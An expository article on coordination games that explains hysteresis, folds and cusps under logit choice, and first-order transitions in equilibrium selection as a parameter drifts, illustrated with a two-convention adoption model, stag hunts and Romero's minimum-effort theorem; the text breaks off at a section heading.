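# Hysteresis and First-Order Transitions in Equilibrium Selection under Gradual Change

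## Coordination games and the choice between two equilibria

In a coordination game each player does better by choosing what the others choose, so more than one outcome can sustain itself. A network protocol, for example, is worth little to someone whose correspondents all use another one. A population that has settled on one protocol can therefore keep it even after a rival has slowly improved to the point where everyone would prefer to share the rival. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, count among such cases the Internet's long-awaited move from IPv4 to IPv6, the newer system of network addresses, and the persistence of vehicles that emit carbon dioxide. Alternatives already exist, and the main obstacle, they argue, is incentives rather than technology.

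Each person in such a population who stays with the old standard may be choosing well, given what everyone else uses, yet all of them are worse off than they could be. Several small improvements in the new standard may change nothing before one more sets off a wholesale switch. Two ideas from physics describe this pattern. Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on the path that led to it. In a first-order transition, the state that a system favours overall jumps to a distant one instead of moving there gradually.

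### Best replies, equilibria and basins

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. An action is a best reply if no other action would earn the player more, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone plays a best reply, so nobody gains by changing alone.

*Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey by van Damme (2002), derives this condition from a consistency test: a theory that recommends actions to players is self-defeating if a player who knows the theory has a reason to deviate from it. Several outcomes often pass this test. Stricter tests do little to narrow the choice, because many games have more than one strict equilibrium, in which each player's action is the only best reply to the others' actions, and strict equilibria pass every test van Damme reviews.

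A natural way to describe a large population is by the share of people using each action and a rule for how those shares change. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, focus mainly on the replicator equation, under which an action spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. An equilibrium is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close and returns to it, and unstable if some small disturbance grows. The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of starting points that lead to it. Strict equilibria are stable under the replicator equation, so a game with two of them has two basins, and where a population ends up depends on where it starts.

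### The two-convention game

Suppose a large population chooses between two conventions, Old and New. If a share x of people use New, each of them earns x + b, while each person using Old earns 1 − x. The terms x and 1 − x reflect that each convention is worth more when more people use it. The parameter b is New's advantage over Old apart from the number of users. It is negative when New is the worse product, and it is the parameter that changes gradually.

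This setup goes back to Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which studies either-or choices whose payoff depends on how many others choose the same. It opens with ice hockey players who would not individually choose to wear helmets, partly for fear of ridicule. Under the adjustment rule, the share choosing an option rises when that option currently pays more than the other and falls when it pays less. This rule is implicit in Schelling and explicit in the lecture *Discontinuous Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*.

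In the two-convention game, New has the higher payoff when x + b exceeds 1 − x, or equivalently when x is above (1 − b)/2. If everyone uses Old, each player earns 1 and a lone player who switched to New would earn b, so everyone using Old is an equilibrium as long as b is below 1. If everyone uses New, each player earns 1 + b and a lone player who switched to Old would earn 0, so everyone using New is an equilibrium as long as b is above −1. Both conditions hold for every b between −1 and 1, so the game is bistable in that range, meaning that it has two stable equilibria at the same value of b.

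Between them lies the mixed state x = (1 − b)/2, where the two conventions give the same payoff. It is also a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching, but it is unstable. If slightly more people use New, New becomes the better choice and its share rises to 1. If slightly fewer do, its share falls to 0. This state is therefore the border between the two basins. For New to spread by itself, more than half the population must use it at b = 0, more than a quarter at b = 0.5, and more than one person in twenty at b = 0.9. Even at b = 0.9, a population in which only 2% use New will drift back to Old.

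In a closely related model by Leonardos and colleagues, a wasteful, entrenched technology competes with a cheaper one. When the payoff per user rises in proportion to a technology's share, the incentives to switch are the same as in the two-convention game, with b equal to the extra cost of the entrenched technology relative to the size of the network benefit.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

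New could be called the better convention in two senses, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply for a player who has no idea what the others will do and so treats them as equally likely to choose either action.

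The two criteria agree in the game as it stands. When b is positive, New is payoff-dominant because each player earns 1 + b if everyone uses New and 1 if everyone uses Old. New is also risk-dominant, because at x = 1/2 it earns 1/2 + b and Old earns 1/2. Van Damme describes an equivalent test that compares what a player loses by deserting each equilibrium alone. A player loses 1 + b by leaving New and 1 − b by leaving Old, and in a symmetric game the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss. New also has the larger basin here, because the border of its basin is more than halfway from New to Old. Risk dominance and the larger basin coincide here because there is a single population. For games between two distinct populations, Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare them as separate criteria.

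To separate the two meanings, suppose that use of New benefits everybody, as cleaner cars benefit people who do not drive them. Everyone receives an additional e·x, with e positive, whichever convention they use. Users of New then earn x + b + e·x and users of Old earn 1 − x + e·x. The added term is the same for both, and in a large population one person's choice has a negligible effect on x, so the term changes nobody's choice. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general result that the replicator equation does not change when a constant is added to one column of the payoff matrix, which lists what every action earns against one particular action of the opponent. The equilibria, their basins and the border at (1 − b)/2 therefore stay the same.

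The equilibrium payoffs do change. When everyone uses New, each person now receives 1 + b + e, so New is payoff-dominant from b = −e upward but still risk-dominant only from b = 0 upward. When b is between −e and 0, everyone is better off if all use New, but New is the riskier choice.

The stag hunt, game theory's standard example of this conflict, is the same game in different units. In van Damme's version, two hunters who cooperate earn 4 each. If only one cooperates, that hunter earns 0 and the other, who plays safe, earns 3. If both play safe, they earn 2 each. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a hunter thinks the other will cooperate with probability above 2/3. Multiplying every payoff by 2/3 and then subtracting 1/3 gives the two-convention game with b = −1/3 and e = 5/3.

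### Selecting an equilibrium from the game alone

Economists call the question of which equilibrium to expect the equilibrium selection problem. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that people doing applied work have often settled it by introspection, custom or convenience, or by picking whichever equilibrium fits the data. In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten sought a theory that recommends exactly one equilibrium in every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure. Their criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance, and they gave precedence to payoff dominance where the two conflict.

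Van Damme does not find Harsanyi and Selten's reasons compelling, and he reports that they were not entirely at ease with them either. Robert Aumann objects to the idea that players could simply talk and agree on the better equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hunter who means to play safe still gains if the other cooperates, earning 3 instead of 2. Such a hunter would also urge cooperation, so the urging carries no information about what a hunter will do.

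Later theoretical results tended to support risk dominance. Van Damme describes a result he obtained with Hans Carlsson for games in which players observe the payoffs with a slight error. In a stag hunt where playing safe earns s, or s + 1 if the other player cooperates, a player who observes a very high s will play safe whatever the other does. A player who observes a slightly lower s knows that the other may have seen a higher value and will then play safe, so they play safe too. The same reasoning extends to lower values of s, and a matching argument extends cooperation upward from very low values. The two arguments meet at s = 3/2, where the risk-dominant equilibrium switches from cooperating to playing safe. Models in which people occasionally choose at random also tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

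Players' attitudes to risk may also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) simulates two populations, one of which can choose a safe payoff of 4 or an action that pays 7 if the other population matches it and 1 if not. The more risk-seeking that population is, the more runs end at the equilibrium that pays it 7. All the runs start from the same state and stop after a fixed time, so they are better evidence that risk attitudes can influence the outcome than that they determine it.

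Apply the two criteria of Harsanyi and Selten to a drifting b, and each gives a single switching point. Payoff dominance changes sides at b = −e and risk dominance at b = 0, and it makes no difference whether b is rising or falling. A population that adjusts step by step behaves quite differently. With e = 0.5:

| b | Share needed for New to spread | Payoff if all use Old | Payoff if all use New | Payoff-dominant | Risk-dominant | Population starting near Old | Population starting near New |
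|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 90% | 1 | 0.7 | Old | Old | stays at Old | stays at New |
| −0.2 | 60% | 1 | 1.3 | New | Old | stays at Old | stays at New |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 | 2.0 | New | New | stays at Old | stays at New |

In the bottom row both criteria favour New, and moving to New would double everyone's payoff, yet a population that starts near Old stays there. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, concludes that it is a mistake to look for one equilibrium per game where hysteresis is present, because the same game can have different outcomes after different histories. Leonardos and colleagues similarly argue that most standard solution concepts ignore the history of play, so they are of little use for predicting whether a population can escape lock-in unless one adds a model of how people adjust. Crawford also doubts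 that theory alone can resolve the matter, and recalls Schelling's comparison with trying to prove by formal deduction that a joke must be funny.

### Choices that are only mostly right

So far everyone has picked the better action without fail. Real people misjudge, experiment and have private reasons, and a common way to allow for this is the logit response, a rule under which better actions are chosen more often but not always. In the two-convention game the probability that a person who is reconsidering picks New is

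P(New) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2x − 1 + b)))

where 2x − 1 + b is simply the payoff of New minus the payoff of Old. The precision β sets how sharply choice follows payoff. Its inverse, 1/β, is the noise, which Leonardos and colleagues call the temperature by analogy with physics. If 10% of people use New and b = 0.5, New earns 0.3 less than Old. With β = 2 about 35% of those reconsidering would pick New all the same, and with β = 10 about 5% would.

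An equilibrium is now a share x at which the fraction choosing New equals the fraction already using it. This is the quantal response equilibrium from *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995). At β = 0 people choose at random, and the only equilibrium is x = 1/2. At high β and moderate b there are again two stable equilibria, one where almost everyone uses Old and one where almost everyone uses New, with an unstable equilibrium between them.

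McKelvey and Palfrey show that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the error goes to zero. In almost every game, the logit form also selects one Nash equilibrium, the one at the end of the branch that starts from random choice. When b is positive, this branch starts at one half, never drops below it, and ends at New. But a population that has used Old for decades did not start from random choice.

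### Hysteresis and slowness

The word hysteresis comes from a Greek verb for lagging behind, but a time lag alone is not hysteresis. Morris points out in *What is Hysteresis?* that nobody would call a device hysteretic if it merely repeated its input one second late. James Ewing coined the term in an 1885 paper on magnetism, which Morris quotes. Ewing had loaded and unloaded a stretched wire and found that its thermoelectric properties differed widely at the same load, depending on whether the load was rising or falling. The speed of loading made no noticeable difference, and the properties did not drift when he held the load constant.

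Dennis Bernstein offers a practical test for hysteresis in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007). The tester moves the input up and down, plots the output against it, and repeats this more and more slowly. Almost any system traces a loop at first, but the loop closes up if the system was only slow to respond and persists if it is hysteretic. A thermostat set to 70 °F, for example, might start the furnace at 68 and stop it at 72. At 70 the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house is warming or cooling, however slowly the temperature changes.

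In each of two populations, a tenth of the people reconsider their choice each year. In the first, nobody cares what others use, and New is worth b while Old is worth nothing. Once b turns positive, the share using New reaches 10% after a year, 19% after two and about 65% after ten. Nearly everyone eventually switches, and if b drifted over centuries instead of years, the delay would be hardly noticeable.

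The second population plays the two-convention game. It starts with 2% using New, and b rises to 0.5 and stops. New now earns 0.52 and Old earns 0.98, so everyone who reconsiders picks Old. Ten years later, fewer than 1% use New. That share would keep falling with more time, and a slower rise in b would not have made the population switch. If b had instead fallen to 0.5 from a higher value, with 98% already using New, the same population would have stayed with New.

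In this sense, hysteresis means that the present equilibrium depends on the path the parameters took to their present values. Morris defines a hysteretic system as one that has several stable equilibria and settles much faster than its inputs change. Bernstein adds that rising and falling inputs must lead to different equilibria. The two-convention game meets that condition because a population that always follows the better payoff leaves Old only near b = 1, where Old stops being an equilibrium, and leaves New only near b = −1.

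In a finite population, random deviations may lead enough people to try New at the same time to carry the population over the border, though this can take an extremely long time. Similarly, according to Morris, thermal fluctuations can change a magnet's magnetization while the applied field is constant, so Ewing's observation that it makes no difference how fast the field changes is only approximately true, and the approximation is good only when thermal effects are weak.

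## How an equilibrium vanishes as a parameter changes

A population that never errs stays with Old until b reaches 1. When people choose by the logit rule, a few of them are always trying New. Their number grows as b rises, and each one makes New slightly more attractive to the rest. At some value of b well below 1, the equilibrium near Old ceases to exist and the population leaves Old.

### The S-shaped curve

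The calculation is easier with m = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 when everyone uses Old to 1 when everyone uses New. New's payoff advantage is then m + b, and the condition for a logit equilibrium becomes

m = tanh(β(m + b)/2)

where tanh is a function that climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. No simple formula gives m for a known b, but solving for b is easy:

b = (1/β) ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)) − m

So every m between −1 and 1 is an equilibrium at exactly one value of b. Plotting all these pairs, with b on the horizontal axis and m on the vertical, gives the complete curve of equilibria. Its shape depends on the derivative

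db/dm = 2/(β(1 − m²)) − 1

If β is 2 or less, the derivative is never negative, so the curve always moves right as it climbs and each b has one equilibrium. If β is above 2, the derivative is negative between m = −√(1 − 2/β) and m = +√(1 − 2/β). The curve moves left over that stretch, which gives it an S shape, with three equilibria for every b in a range around zero. The two turning points are the folds, also called saddle-node bifurcations, where a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish.

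If one more person in a hundred uses New, the fraction of people choosing New rises by 2βx(1 − x) percentage points. When that number is below 1, each wave of followers is smaller than the last and the population settles. At a fold it equals 1, which is the same condition as before. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, this requires β to be at least 2.

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2012) derives the same folds for a pair of learners who each keep a running estimate of what each action earns and choose between actions by the logit rule. It also shows that the two outer equilibria are stable and the middle one is unstable. Any amount of noise rules out endless cycling, so a pair that has lost its equilibrium must end up at another one.

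### Once around the loop

At β = 4, the folds lie at m = −0.707 and m = 0.707, where 14.6% and 85.4% of people use New. The formula for b gives 0.266 at the first fold and −0.266 at the second. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, finds the same thresholds, after conversion to these units, in a model of couples whose attempts to repair a misunderstanding benefit them only if both partners try. The table lists the equilibria at several values of b.

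| b | Stable share near Old | Unstable share between them | Stable share near New |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.6% | none | none |
| −0.2 | 0.9% | 71.5% | 93.7% |
| 0 | 2.1% | 50% | 97.9% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 28.5% | 99.1% |
| 0.25 | 9.9% | 20.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | none | none | 99.4% |

As b increases slowly from −0.3, use of New rises from 0.6% to 2.1% at b = 0, where the two conventions are equally good, and to 9.9% at b = 0.25. The lower equilibrium disappears just past b = 0.266, when nearly 15% use New. At every share from there up to about 99%, more people now choose New than currently use it, so the share rises to 99.3%.

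If b then falls again, the population does not switch back at 0.266, because the equilibrium near New still exists there. The share using New slips to 97.9% at b = 0, 93.7% at b = −0.2 and about 85% near b = −0.266. Just below b = −0.266, it drops to less than 1%. Between the two folds, the value of b alone does not determine which convention people use.

Some signs appear as the system approaches the fold. Suppose an outside event adds 100 lasting users to New in a large population. Counting the people who follow them, New gains about 120 users at b = 0 and about 350 at b = 0.25. The border between the basins also moves closer to Old, and it is nearer than the payoffs alone would suggest. At b = 0.2, New has a lower payoff than Old until 40% use it, yet the border is at 28.5%. When 35% use New, its payoff is 0.1 lower than Old's, but about 40% of the people reconsidering pick it anyway,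 so its share grows.

As b increases toward the fold, New improves, but the average payoff falls from 0.96 at b = 0 to 0.79 at the fold. More people try New, where they find few others, and their absence makes Old less useful to everyone else. After the jump, the average is 1.25. Someone who judged the improvements in New by their effect on the average payoff at any point before the jump would conclude that they were harmful.

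### The cusp

Less noise moves the folds apart:

| β | Noise 1/β | Old branch ends at b | Share using New there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | no fold | – |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.5% |

The New branch ends at the same values with a minus sign, so the folds form two lines in a plane with b on one axis and 1/β on the other. The lines start at b = −1 and b = 1 when there is no noise and draw together as noise increases, meeting at b = 0 and 1/β = 0.5. Close to that point, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2/β)^(3/2), so they meet in a sharp tip, called a cusp. The game is bistable between the lines and has a single equilibrium everywhere else.

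A population can therefore move from Old to New without a jump by going around the tip of the cusp. If noise rises above 0.5, b then turns positive, and noise falls again, the share using New changes smoothly throughout. The cusp can also lead populations that start out almost identical to different equilibria. Suppose two populations have β = 1, one with b = 0.01 and the other with b = −0.01. About half of each uses New. If choices in both gradually become more precise while b stays fixed, the first population ends at New and the second at Old.

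Kianercy and Galstyan draw this second kind of diagram, with the payoffs fixed and the noise varying. In their stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 6 each, two hare hunters earn 2 each, and if only one hunts stag, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3. Hunting stag is the better choice if the other hunter does so with probability above 2/5. This is the two-convention game at b = 0.2 with the payoff differences multiplied by 2.5. As noise rises from zero, the equilibrium near hare meets the unstable one and both vanish, at a noise level of about 0.73 in the stag hunt's payoff units. The risk-dominant equilibrium, near stag, survives and moves gradually towards random choice. The branches can merge continuously only when neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, as at b = 0.

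If two players differ in how noisy they are, one can fall below the threshold provided the other is far enough above it. Litchiowong multiplies each player's precision by the strength of that player's incentive to match the other, and shows that an equilibrium can become unstable only if the product of the two resulting numbers exceeds 16. Players at 3 and 6 meet this condition, since their product is 18, but two players at 3 do not. The condition is not sufficient, because stability also depends on where the equilibria lie.

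More surprisingly, Kianercy and Galstyan find that noise can create extra equilibria even in games with a single Nash equilibrium. If one player has an action that is always better and the other only wants to coordinate, moderate noise in the first player's choices can create two more equilibria, which disappear when that noise is very low or very high. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can therefore still have folds. When both players are equally noisy, though, extra equilibria appear only in games that have several Nash equilibria.

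### Different tastes instead of mistakes

A population can leave a bad convention without anyone making mistakes, because the logit formula also describes people who differ in their tastes. Suppose each person has a fixed taste t for New and picks New whenever 2x − 1 + b + t is above zero. If tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, with mean zero and scale 1/β, the share of people who pick New is exactly what the logit formula gives. The S-curve, the folds and the cusp are therefore unchanged, with 1/β now measuring how much people differ. The standard deviation of tastes is about 1.81/β, and the folds disappear once it exceeds 0.91. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, obtain the corresponding result for a general model of social influence, in which several equilibria appear once the influence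 passes a threshold.

Diversity works this way because a diverse population has no large group about to switch. When New's share rises by one percentage point, its payoff advantage rises by 0.02, and people whose tastes lie in a strip of that width switch. If the density of tastes is below 1/2 everywhere, the strip holds less than one percent of the population and the response dies out. The amount of diversity needed therefore depends on the shape of the distribution. Normally distributed tastes need a standard deviation of at least 0.80, while tastes spread evenly over an interval need only 0.58. A population divided into two tight camps may have a very large standard deviation and still tip, one camp at a time.

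Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, work this out for general distributions, using the example of a product that is worth more to each buyer when more people own it. They find that the pattern of equilibria depends only on a few qualitative features of the distribution, such as how many peaks it has and whether it is bounded. They also caution that fixed tastes and momentary noise are equivalent only under three conditions: the distribution of tastes must match the choice rule, people in the noisy version must respond to the current state of the population without looking ahead, and the population must be infinitely large.

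Even then, the individuals behave differently. When 15% use New, everyone uses it about 15% of the time under momentary noise, whereas under fixed tastes the same 15% use it all the time, each playing a best reply. The fixed-taste version seems more plausible for choices like software, where people rarely switch at random but often have lasting reasons to differ. It also changes the interpretation of the falling payoffs before the jump, because the early users of New get something they personally value that a count of network benefits leaves out.

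### An advantage that reaches nobody alone

The fold at b = 1 in the game without noise depends on New earning x + b, which gives even a lone user the full benefit of b. Suppose instead that the advantage comes entirely from contact with other users, so New earns (1 + b)x. For example, a new standard for video calls may have a far better picture, but that doesn't help someone who has nobody to call.

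When everyone else uses Old, a lone user of New now earns nothing, while the others earn 1. This holds for any b, so with exact best replies Old remains stable however good New becomes. New spreads only if its share of users exceeds 1/(2 + b). This threshold falls from 40% at b = 0.5 to 10% at b = 8 and 1% at b = 98, but it never reaches zero. Gradual improvement in New will therefore not cause a switch in this game unless something else raises New's share above the threshold.

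Noise restores the fold, since there are then always a few users of New for others to meet, but the fold may occur at a very large b. At β = 4 the Old branch ends at b = 3.28, compared with 0.27 when lone users benefit. At β = 10 it ends at about b = 808, compared with 0.61. A forecast that a population will eventually switch therefore depends much more on what an early adopter gains alone than on how good the new convention would be if everybody used it.

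### Romero's theorem for the minimum-effort game

Romero proves that folds exist in the minimum-effort game, a well-known game with more than two players. Each of N players chooses a low effort xL or a high effort xH, and receives the lowest effort anyone has chosen minus a cost c for each unit of their own effort. The game describes, for example, a team that can finish only when its slowest member does. For any c between 0 and 1, everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both equilibria, and the high-effort equilibrium is better for all.

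The theorem states that the logit equilibria of this game show hysteresis as c changes, provided that the precision λ (the counterpart of β) is greater than

λ* = (N/(N − 1))^N / (xH − xL)

To derive it, let p be the probability that each player chooses high effort, and let D = xH − xL. If all the others choose high effort, which happens with probability p^(N−1), choosing high effort gains a player (1 − c)D compared with low effort. If any of them does not, it loses cD. On average high effort is therefore better by D(p^(N−1) − c), and the equilibrium condition is

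p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λD(p^(N−1) − c)))

As before, it is easier to solve for the parameter:

c = p^(N−1) − (1/(λD)) ln(p/(1 − p))

This c is very large when p is close to 0 and very negative when p is close to 1, so it falls overall. There are several equilibria at the same cost only if it rises somewhere in between. Its derivative is positive when

λD(N − 1) p^(N−1)(1 − p) > 1

The product p^(N−1)(1 − p) is greatest at p = (N − 1)/N. Substituting this value into the condition gives λD > (N/(N − 1))^N, which is the theorem. The 2011 working paper reaches the same threshold, although it drops a minus sign in the equilibrium condition, gets the limits of c wrong, and swaps p and 1 − p in the derivative, which puts the maximum at 1/N.

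For two players the threshold for λD is 4, and the game is the two-convention game in different units, with λD = 2β and c = (1 − b)/2. The threshold falls to 3.38 for three players and 3.16 for four, and approaches 2.72 in very large groups. Romero concludes that hysteresis is more likely in larger groups if their members are equally precise. This is correct, but the theorem guarantees a loop only for some value of the cost c, and the location of the loop matters. With four players the loop first opens near p = 3/4 and a cost of only 0.07, whereas p would be 1/4 at the misplaced maximum.

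Romero also tested the theory in the laboratory, on groups of four with efforts of 1.5 and 6 dollars, and compared the groups at a cost of 0.5. By the theorem, a precision above 0.70 per dollar produces a loop, but the loop extends to a cost of 0.5 only if the precision is at least 1.83. At that value, low effort is stable for all costs above 0.11 and high effort for costs up to 0.5.

The reward for joint success, D, appears in the formula only in the product λD, so raising it has the same effect as reducing noise. Both branches then extend over a wider range of costs. A group stuck at low effort becomes harder to move, because a lone hard worker loses cD, which grows with the reward.

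### Do players stay on their branch?

A logit equilibrium is a condition on play at a single moment, so these calculations don't by themselves show that a population follows one branch until it ends. Romero explicitly assumes that if the equilibrium people are playing shifts continuously as the parameter changes, people keep playing it.

Stability gives a good reason to accept this for a population that adjusts gradually. When b rises from 0.20 to 0.21 at β = 4, the lower equilibrium moves from 6.3% to 6.8%, while the border of its basin is still at about 27%. A population at 6.3% is therefore well inside the basin of the new equilibrium and will move to it. The argument is weaker for a small group of people who can remember and reason about earlier events.

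Romero's data suggest that the assumption is only partly right. Some groups began with a low cost, saw it rise above 1, where low effort is the only Nash equilibrium, and then saw it fall to 0.5. Others began above 1 and came down to 0.5 for the first time. If players followed branches, both should have been at low effort. Yet the groups that had begun at low cost achieved joint high effort in 56% of rounds at that cost, against 13% for the others. The path of the parameter mattered, but having cooperated before also seems to have helped these groups do so again, even after a period in which the theory predicts that their cooperation should have collapsed.

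### The dispute over catastrophe theory

In 1955 the mathematician Hassler Whitney showed that folds and cusps are the only two singularities of smooth maps between planar surfaces that survive small disturbances. Slightly changing the payoffs or the choice rule in the two-convention game will therefore move the folds without removing them. René Thom later extended the classification to seven "elementary catastrophes", and Christopher Zeeman named catastrophe theory and applied it to subjects including stock-market crashes and prison riots. The use of folds and cusps in economics has had a troubled history.

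In 1977 Zahler and Sussmann led a backlash against catastrophe theory. Rosser (2003) reviews the criticisms in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* and accepts a good part of them. Many applications were purely qualitative, and some of the quantitative ones were worse. In a study of riots at Gartree Prison, for example, Zeeman measured tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits, and fitted a cusp to the data. Other critics objected to the mathematics. The theory requires a potential, a single function whose low points are the stable equilibria, and Yves Balasko argued that economic models rarely have one. The theory also does not allow time to be one of the changing parameters. Thom eventually agreed that the main criticism, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded".

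Rosser nevertheless thinks that economists overreacted. Zahler and Sussmann had dismissed Zeeman's model of the stock market as unscientific because some of its traders follow trends instead of having rational expectations. After the American market fell 22% in one day in October 1987, models with such traders became respectable, and by 2003 they were common. Rosser also points to work that did use proper statistics, including a 1986 study by Fischer and Jammernegg that located a cusp in American data at about 7% unemployment and 7% expected inflation. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, similarly blames much of the hostility on overly simple applications that were not designed for statistical testing. By contrast, *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* sets out a step-by-step procedure for economists and finds that it exposes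 the theory's "limited relevance" to their models.

The mathematical objections barely affect the two-convention game, because its S-curve follows from stated payoffs and a stated choice rule, and a system with only one variable always has a potential. With more players and actions, only some games have one. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019) note in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* that potential games do, but that the traditional theory assumes a potential without modelling how people affect each other. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) models the interaction first. It proves that a smooth form of Q-learning, the rule Kianercy and Galstyan study, always converges to logit equilibria in a broad class of potential games, then uses catastrophe theory to describe how those equilibria appear and vanish. The objection about time is stronger, because the S-curve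 is reliable only while b changes slowly compared with people's choices.

A sudden change in behaviour is easy to mistake for a fold. At β = 2 there is no fold for any b, yet the share using New rises from 25% to 75% as b goes from −0.05 to 0.05. On a chart of adoption over time, that could look much like the jump at β = 4. The difference appears only if b goes back down, when the share retraces its path at β = 2 but stays near 98% at β = 4.

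## First-order transitions and the delay in reaching the better equilibrium

At b = 0.2 and β = 4, the two-convention game has one stable equilibrium where 6% of the population uses New and another where 99% does. The S-curve shows both equilibria, but comparing their stability requires the game's potential. The population moves on this potential like a ball rolling downhill, and the potential slowly changes shape as b drifts.

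### A landscape for the two-convention game

Use of New grows whenever the fraction choosing New exceeds the fraction using it, which means whenever tanh(β(m + b)/2) is greater than m. Undoing the tanh turns this condition into

m + b − (1/β) ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)) > 0

A function whose slope is minus the left-hand side always falls in the direction in which the population moves. Integrating gives

V(m) = −m²/2 − bm + (1/β)[(1 + m) ln(1 + m) + (1 − m) ln(1 − m)]

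Setting the slope of V to zero gives the equilibrium formula, so every equilibrium is a flat point of V. The second derivative of V, 2/(β(1 − m²)) − 1, is the earlier expression for db/dm. V therefore has a minimum where the S-curve runs forward and a maximum where it runs backward, and the two merge at a fold.

The term −m²/2 is lowest when everyone agrees, and −bm favors New when b is positive. The last term favors an even split, because there are far more ways for 50 people in 100 to use New than for only 2 to use it. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) includes an extreme case, a game that rewards only unanimity. In that game, a mixed population stays near an even split for a time exponential in the number of players, even though it easily leaves each particular arrangement of choices.

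At β = 4 and b = −0.3, V has a single valley, near Old. Just above b = −0.27, a second valley forms on New's side and deepens as b rises. At b = 0, V is symmetric, with two equally deep valleys and a ridge halfway between them. As b rises further, New's valley becomes the deeper one, and the ridge moves toward Old and its height above Old's valley shrinks. Just below b = 0.27, the ridge disappears and V slopes down all the way from Old to New.

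| b | Height of V at Old | At the ridge | At New | Climb out of Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.358 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.399 |
| 0 | −0.163 | 0 | −0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.1 | −0.069 | 0.010 | −0.260 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.041 | −0.358 | 0.019 |
| 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.066 | −0.407 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | no valley | no ridge | −0.456 | – |

Most of the climb has disappeared by b = 0.2, but use of New is still only 6% at that point, so someone watching only the share would see little sign of the change.

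The depth of a state's valley is also different from how quickly the system recovers from a small disturbance. Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, show this with a model lake that can be either clear or nutrient-rich and murky. The clear state recovers slightly faster from small disturbances, so it is more stable by the usual test. But its valley is 0.036 deep, compared with 0.047 for the murky state, and a simulated lake with random nutrient inflow spent more of its time murky.

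### Freezing and supercooling

Water at ordinary pressure has the same kind of landscape, with a quantity called free energy in place of V. Above 0 °C the liquid has the lower free energy, and below 0 °C ice does, so the deepest minimum switches from liquid to crystal with no intermediate states. Yet clean, still water often stays liquid below 0 °C, and tiny droplets can do so down to nearly −40 °C. This supercooled water is metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances and can last a long time but isn't in the deepest minimum. Adding an ice crystal makes it freeze at once. A population still using Old at b = 0.1 is metastable in the same way.

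The transition is called "first-order" because the first derivative of the deepest valley's height with respect to b jumps at b = 0. The height itself is continuous there, but its derivative, −m, jumps from 0.96 to −0.96 as the deepest valley switches from Old to New.

In a continuous transition the valleys separate gradually. With b held at zero, there is one valley, at an even split, when the noise is above 0.5. As the noise falls below 0.5, this valley divides into two that start close together. They lie at 38% and 62% using New at a noise of 0.49, and reach 2% and 98% only at 0.25. A magnet that gradually gains magnetization as it cools behaves the same way. The resemblance is exact in this case because the standard mean-field equation for magnets also gives the equilibria of a two-choice game with logit noise, as Antonov, Leonidov and Semenov (2023) point out in *Transition between metastable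 equilibria*.

### Three thresholds

Suppose again that wider use of New benefits everyone, with e = 0.5. V does not include this benefit, because it doesn't affect anyone's choice. As b rises at β = 4, a population that all uses New becomes better off than one that all uses Old once b passes −0.5. New's valley becomes the deeper one at b = 0, the crossing point. Old's valley disappears at the fold, b ≈ 0.27, and a population that rolls downhill does not switch to New until then.

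The value −0.5 comes from comparing two unanimous populations, and with this much noise New can't yet sustain itself at that value. New's valley appears at about −0.27. From about −0.26 onward, people near New earn more on average than people near Old.

The population's loss depends on how fast b drifts. If b rises by 0.01 a year, it takes 26 years to go from −0.26 to the crossing point and about 27 more to reach the fold. If one unit is a year's payoff in an all-Old population, each person loses about 7 units in the first period and about 18 in the second, compared with living at New's equilibrium, because New keeps improving while hardly anyone uses it. A population that moved at the crossing point would avoid only the second loss.

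### Jump at the crossing point or at the fold

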